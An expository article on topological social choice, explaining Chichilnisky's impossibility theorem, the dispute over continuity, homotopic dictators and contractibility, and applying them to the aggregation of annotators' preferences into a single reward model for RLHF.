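# Can diverse human preferences be aggregated continuously into a single reward signal?

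## What does it mean to combine preferences continuously into one reward?

Topological social choice is the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one group preference continuously, so that a slight change in what individuals want never causes a large change in the outcome. It is part of social choice theory, the branch of economics concerned with voting and other collective decisions, and uses methods from topology, the mathematics of shape and continuous change. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky started the field around 1980. In *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980), she traced the paradoxes of voting in part to the shape of the space formed by ordinal preferences, which record which of two options is better but not by how much. Only some spaces of preferences, roughly those without holes, allow a continuous rule that treats everyone alike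 and adopts any preference they all share.

Developers of language models face a version of this problem whenever they train a system on the judgments of people who disagree. Few papers have applied the topological theorems directly to that case, so much of the connection has to come from the definitions.

### From comparisons to a score

For example, a developer might show a hundred annotators two answers to a request for advice on lending money to a relative. Answer A is long and formal, and answer B is short and casual. Seventy annotators prefer A and thirty prefer B. The developer wants to build a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt one numerical score, and then use the scores to train the language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this procedure, reinforcement learning from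 human feedback (RLHF).

The raw data are records of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. To turn them into scores, the developer assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response y beats response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps a reward gap of zero to a probability of 0.5 and a large positive gap to a probability near 1. To find the reward r that makes the recorded choices most probable, training minimises the sum, over all records, of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. For the lending question alone, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, since σ then gives 0.7. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same constant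 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model, called the policy at this stage, to maximize its responses' average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. A parameter β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At the exact optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr). If the original model produced only A and B, equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model produces A 70% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With β = 5 it produces A about 99% of the time, so B almost never appears even though thirty people preferred it.

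How much that matters depends on why the annotators disagreed. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy readings of one common truth. That fairly describes a hundred people checking a sum, but not a hundred people who differ over how blunt advice about family money should be, since each may have reported a settled preference without error. Fitting one score to such labels aggregates preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) accordingly treats RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) determines the voting rule.

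### Preferences as directions

In the general theory, a preference space P is the set of all preferences a person may hold, with a notion of which preferences are close to each other. A profile is a list (p₁, …, pₙ) of n people's preferences, and an aggregation rule is a function F that takes a profile and returns one preference in P. For example, if people submit rankings, F returns a single ranking, not a lottery over rankings or a set of rankings to choose from.

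For a simple example of a preference space, suppose an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of two qualities of a response, say its length and its formality, so that r(y) = w₁ · length(y) + w₂ · formality(y). Either weight may be negative, because some people want shorter or more casual answers. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which of two responses the annotator prefers, so the ranking depends only on the direction of (w₁, w₂). That direction is a linear preference, and we can describe it by an angle. Someone at 0° wants longer answers and does not care about formality, someone at 90° wants more formal answers and does not care about length, and someone at 225° wants short and casual answers in equal measure. Each direction is a point on a circle of radius one, so the preference space is a circle. With three qualities it is the surface of a ball, and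 with more it is a higher-dimensional sphere.

Every comparison cuts this circle in half. If y is two units longer than y′ and one unit less formal, an annotator at angle θ prefers y exactly when 2 cos θ − sin θ > 0, which holds for θ between about −117° and 63°. A single label shows which half the annotator is in, and labels on many different pairs narrow the annotator's position to a short arc.

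Researchers on reward learning already use similar models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes linear social choice, which represents each voter as a direction in a fixed embedding space, the space of numerical features a model uses to represent responses. Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, represents each annotator as a list of weights on a small set of shared reward features. Those weights have a length as well as a direction, and we get the circle only if we discard the length. Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) discard it in *Social choice with infinite populations*, reasoning that the ordering matters in social choice and the utility values do not. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses the length, so doubling an annotator's weights turns a 70% chance of preferring A into one of about 84%.

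The general framework of Chichilnisky and Heal allows nonlinear preferences. In it, a preference assigns each possible option an arrow of length one that points in the direction of fastest improvement from that option. Two preferences are close if their arrows are close at every option. A linear preference is the special case in which the arrow is the same everywhere. Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, showed that the conditions below conflict even when everyone's preferences are linear.

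### Continuity, anonymity and unanimity

An aggregation rule F is continuous if small changes in individual preferences never cause a jump in the group preference. Formally, for every profile and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that if each person's preference moves a distance of less than δ, the group preference moves a distance of less than ε. Kelly, in a textbook chapter, motivates the condition with a voting machine that sometimes swaps two options on a ballot or miscounts votes. A good rule should not let such errors change the outcome drastically. Annotators make similar errors when they misread prompts or click carelessly.

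One rule that breaks the condition is to adopt the direction that the most annotators hold, with ties going to the largest angle. If five annotators hold 20°, 20°, 80°, 120° and 200°, the group preference is 20°. If one of the first two then moves to 21°, all five directions are tied and the group preference jumps to 200°.

Continuity does not guarantee that labelling errors will have small effects, for two reasons. First, a labelling error flips a whole answer, which turns the arrow representing a person's preference only slightly only if the developer infers each person's preference from many answers. Second, continuity does not limit how sharply the result can change in response to a small change in preferences. In the lending example, with β = 50, a move from 50% to 51% of annotators in favour of A raises its probability under the trained model from 50% to about 88%.

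Anonymity means that the result does not change when people swap preferences: F(p₁, …, pₙ) = F(p_π(1), …, p_π(n)) for every reordering π of the n people. Reward training comes close to this because the loss is a sum over records that don't identify the annotator. It falls short when annotators label different numbers of pairs, since someone who labels ten times as many pairs as another contributes ten times as many terms to the sum.

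Unanimity requires that if everyone holds the same preference, the group preference is that one: F(p, …, p) = p for every p in P. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) also writes this as an equation between maps, in which copying one preference n times and then applying F is the identity map on P. Proofs in the field constantly use this form. For pooled annotators, unanimity rules out a reward that overrides a judgment they all share. Together with continuity, it also keeps the group preference near the members' preferences when they nearly agree. However, the two conditions do not directly restrict the group preference when ninety-nine people agree and one holds the opposite view.

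A rule that satisfies all of these conditions is called a Chichilnisky rule, a name already used in *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994). Any two of the conditions are easy to satisfy together. A rule that always returns the same preference is continuous and anonymous. A rule that always returns the first annotator's preference is continuous and unanimous. The rule that jumped from 20° to 200° is anonymous and unanimous.

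These conditions resemble those of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory. *Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) states the theorem this way: no rule for ranking three or more options can accept every possible profile, rank a above b whenever everyone does (the weak Pareto principle), have no dictator, and make the group's ranking of a and b depend only on how individuals rank a and b (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Anonymity is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and unanimity is weaker than the Pareto principle. The larger change is that continuity replaces independence as the condition linking the outcomes of different profiles. Neither condition implies the other. Independence keeps the group's ranking of a pair the same when people change only their views of other options, while continuity requires that small changes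 in individual preferences have only a small effect on the whole group preference.

### The dispute over continuity

Economists have argued about this substitution since the 1980s, mostly because continuity has no meaning until someone specifies which preferences are close. Lauwers points out that every map is continuous under the discrete topology, in which no preference counts as close to any other. He finds that topology natural for a short list of candidates, where requiring continuity therefore excludes no aggregation rule. *Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox* (Chèze, 2016) likewise describes classical social choice as aggregation with the discrete topology. Lauwers argues that when options and preferences vary smoothly, observers cannot tell neighbouring preferences apart, so it is reasonable to require that the outcome not depend on the difference.

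Le Breton and Uriarte (1990), in *On the Robustness of the Impossibility Result in the Topological Approach*, argued that Chichilnisky's impossibility result depends essentially on the topology. They obtained positive results with the topology of closed convergence, which is common in the theory of markets. Baigent and Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice*, rejected both topologies. They replied that popularity elsewhere does not justify closed convergence, since "vices are popular, as well as virtues". Market theorists can justify it because people whose preferences are close under it buy similar things, but Baigent and Huang held that preferences in social choice have no such outward manifestation. They thought it significant that nobody had written down axioms that single out one topology on preferences. For a finite list of options, they preferred an old and well-understood distance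 that measures how much two rankings disagree.

Chichilnisky (1991), in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*, answered that the conditions under which her axioms can be satisfied hold in all topologies. She also constructed rules that satisfy the axioms for several families of preferences with a single best option, using closed convergence as well as her original topology. Lauwers calls her attitude pragmatic: economists should use topological methods if they help to join social choice to the rest of economics. Baigent (2010), in *Topological theories of social choice*, again examined the case for continuity critically, because all the field's main results depend on it.

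The objection about outward manifestations is much weaker for annotators, because outward manifestations are almost all they produce. If two annotators' directions on the circle differ by α degrees, and the difference in length and formality between paired responses is equally likely to point any way, then by elementary geometry the annotators disagree on a fraction α/180 of the pairs. A difference of 9° therefore means disagreement on 5% of comparisons. Counting disagreements, the method Baigent and Huang favoured for finite rankings, thus reproduces ordinary distance along the circle. Baigent and Huang do not claim this result, which is derived here and relies on responses that vary in every direction. If there were only four canned answers, the annotators would fall into a handful of groups, and the discrete topology would again be the natural one.

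Baigent and Huang raised a subtler objection about anonymity. Chichilnisky measures the closeness of two profiles person by person, so swapping two annotators with opposite views moves the profile a long way, even though the pool of opinions stays the same. Baigent proposed treating profiles that differ only in their order as a single point. This is sensible for records without names, but it doesn't change any theorems because, as Lauwers explains, every continuous anonymous rule in Chichilnisky's version corresponds to exactly one continuous rule in Baigent's.

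Baigent proposed proximity preservation as a substitute for continuity in finite settings: if profile A is closer to profile B than to profile C, then A's outcome must be at least as close to B's outcome as to C's. In *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?* (2004), Wu-Hsiung Huang (not Baigent's co-author) proved that with three or more people, no rule can satisfy both this condition and a requirement even weaker than unanimity, that every possible outcome results from some unanimous profile. He suggested that a condition so easily violated may not be a natural one to impose.

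Huang's later objection concerns continuity itself and is more relevant to reward models. Take the utility functions x, x/2, x/3 and so on, for x between 0 and 1. They converge to the constant function 0, which represents total indifference, yet every one of them ranks the options the same way, with more x always better, so the rankings do not converge to indifference. *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* (Huang, 2009) concludes that the discontinuity arises from reducing utilities to orderings, not from the aggregation. Huang proved that continuous, anonymous rules satisfying the Pareto principle do exist if their output is a utility function. A reward model is such a function, but that does not settle whether it escapes the impossibility, because a developer who uses its scores only to rank responses still reduces utilities to an ordering.

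### Shrinking a space to a point

Whether a Chichilnisky rule exists depends on whether the preference space is contractible, meaning that all its points can be moved together, continuously, to a single point without leaving the space. The formal definition uses homotopies. Two continuous maps f and g from a space X to a space Y are homotopic if one can be deformed continuously into the other. This requires a continuous map H, called a homotopy, that takes a point x of X and a time t between 0 and 1 to a point of Y, with H(x, 0) = f(x) and H(x, 1) = g(x) for every x. A space X is contractible if its identity map, which leaves every point in place, is homotopic to a map that sends every point to a single point x₀ of X.

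A disc is contractible because each point x can slide along the straight line to x₀, following H(x, t) = (1 − t)x + t·x₀. The same formula works for any convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It fails on a circle because the lines run through the interior, which is not part of the space. No other formula works either, because a contraction would deform a path that runs once around the circle into a path that stands still. The number of times a closed path winds around the circle is always a whole number, so it cannot change continuously from one to zero. Removing a single point from the circle removes this obstacle, because what remains is an arc that one can straighten and shrink to a point.

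The circle represents annotators' linear preferences by direction alone. The disc also keeps the length of each arrow, up to a maximum of one, and its centre, the arrow of length zero, represents total indifference. On the disc, the ordinary average (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n is a Chichilnisky rule. On the circle, the average of two different directions lands inside the disc, and stretching it back to length one recovers a direction. This fails when two annotators have exactly opposite preferences, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. By Chichilnisky's theorem, no Chichilnisky rule exists on the circle.

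## Why can no rule average directions on a circle or sphere?

The two most natural ways to average directions both fail somewhere on the circle. Suppose one annotator is at 1° and another at 359°, and both want longer answers and hardly care about formality. Averaging the two numbers gives 180°, which means wanting answers as short as possible. This happens because the numbering of angles has to start somewhere, and directions just either side of the starting point get very different numbers. If the annotator at 359° moves forward by 2°, to 1°, the group preference jumps from 180° to 1°.

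Averaging the arrows instead of the numbers gives a result that doesn't depend on where 0° is placed, and in this case the result is 0°. But suppose one annotator is at 0° and the other is at 179°, which means the second wants shorter answers and very slightly prefers formal ones. The average arrow points to 89.5° and has a length of about 0.009. Stretching it back to length one gives a group preference that puts great weight on formality and almost none on answer length. If the second annotator moves by 2°, to 181°, their slight preference for formal answers becomes a slight preference for casual ones, but the group preference almost reverses, to 270.5°, which is a strong preference for casual answers.

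Chichilnisky proved between 1979 and 1982 that no Chichilnisky rule exists for groups of two or more people, on the circle or on a sphere of any dimension.

### Counting turns

Lauwers's version of the proof counts how many times the group preference goes round the circle as annotators change their preferences. Let F be a continuous rule for n annotators, who all start at 0°. Annotator k turns through a full 360° while the others stay where they are. Every annotator is then back at 0°, so the group preference is back where it began and has made a whole number of turns. This number, d_k, is the degree of annotator k. It is 0 if the group preference returns without going round, 1 if it goes round once in the same direction as annotator k, and −1 if it goes round once in the opposite direction. The degree is the same wherever the other annotators are, because moving them gradually cannot change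 a whole number.

Now let all n annotators turn together, once. The group preference again makes a whole number of turns, D, and the main step of the proof is to show that

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

With two annotators, we can see this by giving annotator 1 a head start of h degrees. Annotator 1 turns h degrees alone, then both turn together until annotator 1 is back at 0°, and then annotator 2 turns the remaining h degrees. If h = 0°, they turn together throughout, and the group preference makes D turns. If h = 360°, annotator 1 finishes before annotator 2 starts, so the group preference makes d₁ turns and then d₂ turns. For every h, both annotators start and finish at 0°, so the group preference makes a whole number of turns. Because the rule is continuous, that number cannot change as h grows from 0° to 360°, so D = d₁ + d₂. With more annotators, staggered starts give the same result.

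Under unanimity, when all the annotators turn together, the group preference turns with them, so D = 1. Under anonymity, all the annotators have the same degree d. The equation becomes n × d = 1, which no whole number d satisfies when n is 2 or more. Chichilnisky (1983) writes in *Social choice and game theory* that, for two people, the axioms would imply that "1 is an even number".

Both failed formulas jump by half a turn when annotator 1 stays at 0° and annotator 2 makes a full turn. The average of the numbers climbs from 0° to 180° and then has to drop back to 0°. The average arrow climbs from 0° to 90°, jumps to 270°, and continues to 360°. For the annotators to have equal shares in the group's turn, a full turn by either one would have to move the group preference half a turn, to the opposite side of the circle. A continuous rule cannot leave it there, because the annotator is back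 at the start and the group preference must be too.

Adding annotators does not help, since each would then need to contribute 1/n of a turn. For infinite populations, Chichilnisky and Heal constructed continuous, non-dictatorial rules that satisfy the Pareto principle. These rules arrange people in a sequence and take the limit of their preferences when there is one. Chichilnisky and Heal acknowledged that the rules are limits of dictatorial ones. Any finite set of people also has no influence, because changing finitely many terms of a sequence does not change its limit. The mathematician Donald Saari (1997), in *Informational geometry of social choice*, argued that results about infinite societies matter only if they reveal something about large finite ones. These results do not, because the impossibility holds for every finite group of two or more.

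For two people on a circle, the theorem is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point in place. In *On fixed point theorems and social choice paradoxes* (1979), Chichilnisky proves that a Chichilnisky rule would exist in this case exactly if some continuous map from the disc to itself moved every point. The profiles can be drawn as a square, with annotator 1's angle along the bottom and annotator 2's up the side. Anonymity makes the half above the diagonal a mirror image of the half below, so we only need to define the rule on the lower triangle. Going round the triangle's border, the group preference makes d turns along the bottom, d turns up the side and −1 turn back along the diagonal. The total, 2d − 1, is odd, so it cannot be zero. But if the rule were also continuous inside the triangle, the total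 would have to be zero, because we could shrink the border to a point without changing the number of turns. Brouwer's theorem in two dimensions rests on the same obstruction, that a continuous map from the border of a disc to a circle extends continuously to the inside only if its net number of turns is zero.

### Spheres and nonlinear preferences

If annotators care about three qualities of a response, the preference space is a sphere, the surface of a ball. The degree of a map from the sphere to itself now replaces the number of turns along a path, because any loop on a sphere can shrink to a point. The degree counts how many times the map wraps the whole sphere around itself, and it is also a whole number that continuous deformation cannot change.

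In Lauwers's proof, the list (1, 0, …, 0) represents annotator 1 covering the sphere once while the others stay still, (0, 1, …, 0) represents annotator 2 doing so, and (1, 1, …, 1) represents everyone covering it together. A continuous rule assigns a whole number to each list, and the number for a sum of lists is the sum of their numbers. Since (1, 1, …, 1) is the sum of the lists for the individual annotators, the equation for D holds as before, and the axioms again lead to n × d = 1. Chèze credits the mathematician Beno Eckmann with an independent proof in 1954, more than twenty years before Chichilnisky's, though according to Lauwers, Eckmann's article shows no sign of a social choice interpretation.

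The theorem also covers smooth preferences whose direction of improvement can vary from one option to another. Suppose a Chichilnisky rule G existed for all such preferences. When everyone's preferences are linear, the direction in which G's group preference improves at any fixed option a would be a point on the sphere. This direction would vary continuously with the profile, would not depend on who holds which preference, and would equal p when everyone holds the linear preference p. So G would give a Chichilnisky rule on the sphere, and no such rule exists. The argument also shows that annotators' linear preferences have no Chichilnisky rule even if the group preference is allowed to be nonlinear.

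Allowing total indifference as an outcome when the arrows cancel does not by itself remove the impossibility. In *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, Chichilnisky extended the result to group preferences whose arrow may vanish at some options. For linear preferences, if the outcomes are the points of the circle and its centre, with nothing in between, the centre is at distance one from every other outcome. The group preference cannot cross that gap continuously, so a continuous rule that ever returns a direction must always return one. Le Breton and Uriarte avoided the impossibility by changing the topology. Lauwers explains that averaging the arrows and returning indifference when they cancel is continuous if every preference counts as close to total indifference. But this very weak notion of continuity permits the group preference to go from 89.5° through indifference to 270.5° while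 one annotator moves by 2°, which the axiom was meant to exclude.

### Giving up one condition

Lauwers's examples on the circle show what each axiom rules out. A constant rule violates unanimity because it gives every annotator degree 0, so the degrees add up to 0 instead of 1.

The median of the angles, measured from 0° up to 360°, satisfies anonymity and unanimity but is not continuous. For annotators at 0°, 40° and 300°, the group preference is 40°. If the first annotator moves by one degree, to 359°, the group preference jumps to 300°, which is 100° away on the circle.

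To keep continuity and unanimity, Lauwers uses a weighted average of two arrows p₁ and p₂ whose weights depend on the distance between them:

F(p₁, p₂) = ν( ‖p₁ − p₂‖ p₁ + (2 − ‖p₁ − p₂‖) p₂ ).

Here ‖p₁ − p₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the arrows' tips, which ranges from 0 to 2, and ν rescales an arrow to length one. When the annotators nearly agree, annotator 2 gets almost all the weight. When they are 60° apart, the distance is 1 and the weights are equal. When they are exactly opposed, the distance is 2 and annotator 1 gets all the weight, so the arrows never cancel. With annotator 1 at 0° and annotator 2 at 179° or 181°, the group preference stays very close to 0°.

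The rule avoids the jump by treating the annotators differently. If annotator 1 is at 0° and annotator 2 at 90°, the group preference is 22.5°, but if they swap positions, it is 67.5°. Annotator 2 can never move the group preference more than 30° away from annotator 1's, so when annotator 2 makes a full turn, the group preference only swings back and forth, while a full turn by annotator 1 takes it all the way around the circle. The rule therefore has degree 1 in annotator 1's preference and degree 0 in annotator 2's, which add up to 1 as unanimity requires.

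Giving up anonymity does not make a rule responsive to everyone. Chèze showed this with two results that assume neither anonymity nor unanimity. The first uses his Twin Condition, which says that when one annotator adopts another's preference, the group preference must move strictly closer to their shared preference, unless it was already there. On a circle or sphere, no continuous rule for three or more people satisfies this. The condition forces the group preference to make one full turn whenever any two annotators turn together, so d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = d₂ + d₃ = 1. Each degree would then have to be one half, but degrees are integers. By a similar argument, no family of continuous rules for groups of different sizes guarantees that a person who joins brings the group preference closer to their own. These conditions are demanding, since even a dictatorship violates them, but they are close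 to what a developer would expect from adding an annotator.

### One person who can force any outcome

Unanimity and continuity are enough to give at least one annotator control over the group preference. The degrees add up to 1, so at least one annotator has a nonzero degree. As that annotator's report makes a full turn, the group preference passes through every direction on the circle. Whatever the others report, this annotator can therefore obtain any group preference by choosing the right report, which may be false. Chichilnisky calls such a person a strong manipulator. Under the weighted rule, it is annotator 1. If annotator 2 reports 0° and annotator 1 prefers 90°, an honest report from annotator 1 produces a group preference of 67.5°, while a report of about 105° produces 90°.

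More than one annotator can have the power to force any outcome. For example, suppose a rule doubles annotator 1's angle and subtracts annotator 2's. This rule is continuous and unanimous, with degrees 2 and −1, and either annotator can force any outcome. But when the annotators are at 40° and 0°, the group preference is 80°. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires the group preference to lie on the shorter arc between two linear preferences that are not exactly opposed.

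Under the Pareto principle, exactly one annotator can force any outcome. To prove this, put everyone except annotator k at 0°. As annotator k approaches 180° from below, the arc that the Pareto principle allows grows to the upper half of the circle. As k approaches from above, it grows to the lower half. By continuity, when k is at 180° the group preference must lie in both halves, so it is either 0° or 180°. If it is 0°, the group preference never reaches 180° wherever annotator k moves, so d_k = 0. If it is 180°, the group preference is never opposite to annotator k's, so it must go around the circle exactly once when k does, and d_k = 1. Since the degrees add up to 1, exactly one annotator has degree 1 and the rest have degree 0.

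With a hundred annotators, any continuous rule that satisfies the Pareto principle singles out one of them. If the other ninety-nine all hold one linear preference and this annotator holds the opposite one, the group adopts this annotator's preference.

Under the no-veto condition, the group must not adopt a lone dissenter's preference when everyone else holds the exact opposite one. Every annotator then has degree 0, so the degrees cannot add up to 1. Lauwers therefore states that for three or more people, no continuous rule satisfies both the Pareto principle and no-veto. A majority rule, which follows the larger camp whenever three or more people split into two exactly opposed camps, satisfies no-veto. If it also satisfies the Pareto principle, it cannot be continuous. Chichilnisky describes majority rules as structurally unstable for this reason.

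Saari found that on spheres of even dimension, such as the surface of an ordinary ball, continuity alone ensures that at most one person has a nonzero degree. He called this conclusion "shocking" because it makes the procedure essentially nonparticipatory for everyone else. That overstates the result if it means that the others have no influence. The weighted rule also works on the surface of a ball, where annotator 2 has degree 0 but can still move the group preference by 30°.

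### How much of a dictator?

Chichilnisky went further and concluded that, in two-person groups, every continuous rule that satisfies the Pareto principle has a homotopic dictator, meaning that the rule can be continuously deformed into one that always returns the same person's preference. Such a rule always resolves exact opposition in favour of the same person, say annotator 1. The group preference is then never exactly opposite to annotator 1's, so sliding it along the shorter arc to annotator 1's preference, for all profiles at once, gives the required deformation, called a homotopy.

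For larger groups, Chichilnisky (1982), in *The Topological Equivalence of the Pareto Condition and the Existence of a Dictator*, also assumed weak positive association. Under this assumption, if the group preference is exactly opposite to annotator k's and all the other annotators then adopt that opposite preference, the group preference must not become k's. Any continuous rule that satisfies this and the Pareto principle can be deformed into the dictatorship of exactly one person. According to Lauwers, Koshevoy later showed that weak positive association is unnecessary on the circle.

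Saari complained that people misread this theorem as uncovering another dictatorship. He compared the circle to a beach around a lake, where a group is choosing a picnic spot. One person picks the site, and another then adjusts it a little, perhaps to get out of the sun. Such a rule can be continuous and unanimous, and it deforms into a dictatorship if the permitted adjustment gradually shrinks to nothing. But two people have still chosen the site, so Saari preferred to speak of a dominant voter. He added that when the two people nearly agree, the one who isn't dominant can have the greater say, as happens under the weighted rule.

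Baigent (2008), in *Harmless Homotopic Dictators*, went further and constructed rules in which the homotopic dictator almost never gets their way. Let annotator 2 be δ degrees from annotator 1, with δ at most 180. The group preference then lies on the shorter arc between them, at

180 × (δ/180)^t degrees

from annotator 1's preference, where t is any number from 1 upwards. All these rules are continuous and satisfy the Pareto principle. When t = 1, the group preference is always annotator 2's, and because t can change gradually, annotator 2 is the homotopic dictator for every t. But with t = 100 and the annotators 90° apart, the group preference is indistinguishable from annotator 1's, and even at 170° apart it differs from annotator 1's by only 0.6°. Annotator 2 prevails only when the two are almost exactly opposed. Baigent concluded that Chichilnisky's theorem is not an impossibility result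 of Arrow's kind, since it does not show that desirable properties lead to an undesirable concentration of power.

Baigent's example shows that a homotopic dictator can have little power in ordinary cases. But the rule it uses is extremely sensitive when the two annotators' preferences are nearly opposite. With t = 100, moving annotator 2 from 179° to 180° away from annotator 1 shifts the group preference by 77°, even though the rule is continuous.

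Annotator 2 can still force any outcome under these rules, which Baigent concedes is power of a certain sort. He argues that anyone worried about manipulation should study it directly rather than through the concept of a homotopic dictator. To use this power, annotator 2 must know annotator 1's preference very precisely. If annotator 1 is at 0°, annotator 2 can obtain a group preference of 90° by reporting about 178.8°. If annotator 1 is instead at 359°, the same report produces about 156°.

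A modest further condition does produce a true dictator. MacIntyre, whose 1998 paper Chèze summarises, required that when one of two people moves closer to the other's preference, the outcome must not become worse for the other. On the circle, the only continuous two-person rules that satisfy this and keep the outcome on the shorter arc are dictatorships. If annotator 1 prevails when the two are exactly opposed, the group preference is then exactly annotator 1's. Annotator 2 can reach any other position by moving closer to annotator 1, and none of these moves may shift the group preference away from annotator 1's. The weighted rule violates the condition. With annotator 1 at 0°, the outcome is 0° when annotator 2 is at 180°, but 30° when annotator 2 moves to 60°. So Saari and Baigent are right that the Pareto principle and continuity do not produce a dictator in the ordinary sense, but their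 examples depend on someone getting a worse outcome when another person moves closer to their view.

When a Pareto rule is deformed into a dictatorship, the intermediate rules need not satisfy the Pareto principle. The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov asked when they all can. They always can under weak positive association. Without that assumption, the main result of *On isotopic dictators and homological manipulators* (2000) is a counterexample, which Lauwers describes as a rule for four people with preferences on the surface of a ball. The rule is continuous and satisfies the Pareto principle, but every deformation of it into a dictatorship violates that principle at some point. Baryshnikov read this as a possibility result, but exactly one of the four people can still force any outcome under this rule, because the degree argument applies to every continuous Pareto rule.

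On a contractible space, being a homotopic dictator doesn't imply having any power. Any two continuous rules on such a space can be deformed into each other, because the outcomes of the first can all be shrunk continuously to a single point, which can then be expanded into the outcomes of the second. On the disc, the rule (1 − t)(p₁ + … + pₙ)/n + t·p₁ changes continuously from the average to the dictatorship of annotator 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. Replacing p₁ with p₂ in the last term leads to the dictatorship of annotator 2 instead. Every annotator is therefore a homotopic dictator under the average, even though it gives them all equal influence.

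## Which preference spaces allow such a rule?

The disc has Chichilnisky rules and the circle has none because the disc is contractible and the circle is not. The same property settles the question for a very large class of spaces, as Chichilnisky and Heal proved in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (1983). Lauwers gives the exact statement:

A path-connected parafinite CW complex P has a Chichilnisky rule for every number of people if and only if P is contractible.

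P is path-connected if a continuous path inside P joins any two preferences. A CW complex is a space we can build in stages, starting with separate points, then attaching line segments by their ends, discs by their borders, solid balls by their surfaces, and so on in higher dimensions. Each of these pieces is a cell. For example, we can build a circle from one point and one segment by gluing both ends of the segment to the point, and the surface of a ball from one point and one disc by gluing the disc's whole border to the point. A complex is finite if it has finitely many cells, and parafinite if it has finitely many in each dimension, even if it has cells in infinitely many dimensions.

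Lauwers reports that Heal and Baryshnikov thought this class large enough to include most or all of the preference spaces that arise naturally in economics, while Horvath pointed to some shortcomings. The class is certainly large enough for annotators whom a developer describes by a fixed number of weights, because any closed and bounded set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities is a finite complex.

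If the space has several disconnected pieces, each piece must be contractible for such a rule to exist, as Fang states for finite complexes. Under the discrete topology, the six strict rankings of three candidates are isolated points, so they have Chichilnisky rules. When annotators' preferences lie in different pieces, a rule may return some fixed preference, because nobody can move continuously from one piece to another. The axioms therefore constrain very little about how a rule settles disagreements between pieces.

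Topologists call a Chichilnisky rule for n people an n-mean, and mathematicians studied n-means before they were used in social choice. According to Hilton's *A New Look at Means on Topological Spaces* (1997), Carathéodory and Aumann were among the first to ask which regions of the line or the plane have one. Eckmann's *Räume mit Mittelbildungen* (1954) used algebraic topology to prove that a compact polyhedron (a shape assembled from finitely many points, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) is contractible if it has an n-mean for every n. His proof requires anonymity and unanimity only up to homotopy. Economists had proved the theorem again by the time Eckmann returned to the subject in *Social choice and topology* (2004).

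### Why a hole rules out a rule

The proof that P must be contractible extends the method of counting turns on the circle. A loop is a path through P that starts and ends at a fixed preference, and we treat two loops as the same if one can be deformed into the other. We add two loops by following one and then the other. With this addition, the loops form the first homotopy group of P. For the circle, this is the group of whole numbers, since only the net number of turns matters. For the disc, the group contains only the zero loop, which stays at the starting preference.

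Loops do not detect every hole. For example, every loop on the surface of a ball can be shrunk to a point, even though the surface encloses a hole. For each k, the k-th homotopy group therefore uses k-dimensional spheres mapped into P instead of loops.

Now let n annotators start at the same preference and follow a loop g together. By unanimity, the group preference also follows g. As on the circle, staggered starts show that this journey is the sum of n loops, in each of which one annotator follows g while the others wait. By anonymity, those n loops are all the same loop a, so

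g = a + a + … + a = n·a.

Every loop in P is therefore n times some other loop, and the same argument works for every homotopy group. On the circle, this gives n × d = 1 again.

Loops can also be added in either order, which means the group they form is abelian. If annotator 1 follows one loop and annotator 2 follows another, the group preference takes a different path depending on who goes first, but the two paths can be deformed into each other. This extends to any two loops because every loop is a multiple of a loop that one annotator produces alone.

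Suppose some homotopy group of P is not zero, and take the lowest such group. By a theorem of Hurewicz, we can compute it from the cells. Since each dimension has only finitely many cells, finitely many elements generate the whole group by addition and subtraction. Every abelian group of this kind is a combination of copies of the whole numbers and of finite cycles, like the twelve hours on a clock. In the whole numbers, 1 is not twice anything. On the clock, twelve times any hour is twelve o'clock, so one o'clock is not twelve times anything. If P has rules for every n, neither kind of component can occur, so all the homotopy groups must be zero. By a theorem of J. H. C. Whitehead, a path-connected CW complex with this property is contractible. Lauwers adds that rules for every prime number of people are enough, since a cycle of length m fails for any prime that divides m.

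### Building a rule on a contractible space

For the converse, Chichilnisky and Heal's construction starts from the ordinary average. We place P in a space with enough coordinates and take its convex hull K, the smallest convex set that contains it. The average of the annotators' preferences always lies in K, though it may lie outside P. When P is contractible, there is a retraction r, a continuous map from K to P that leaves every point of P in place. The rule is

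F(p₁, …, pₙ) = r((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n).

The rule is continuous because both steps are, and anonymous because the average does not depend on the order of the preferences. It is unanimous because the average of n copies of p is p, and r maps p to itself.

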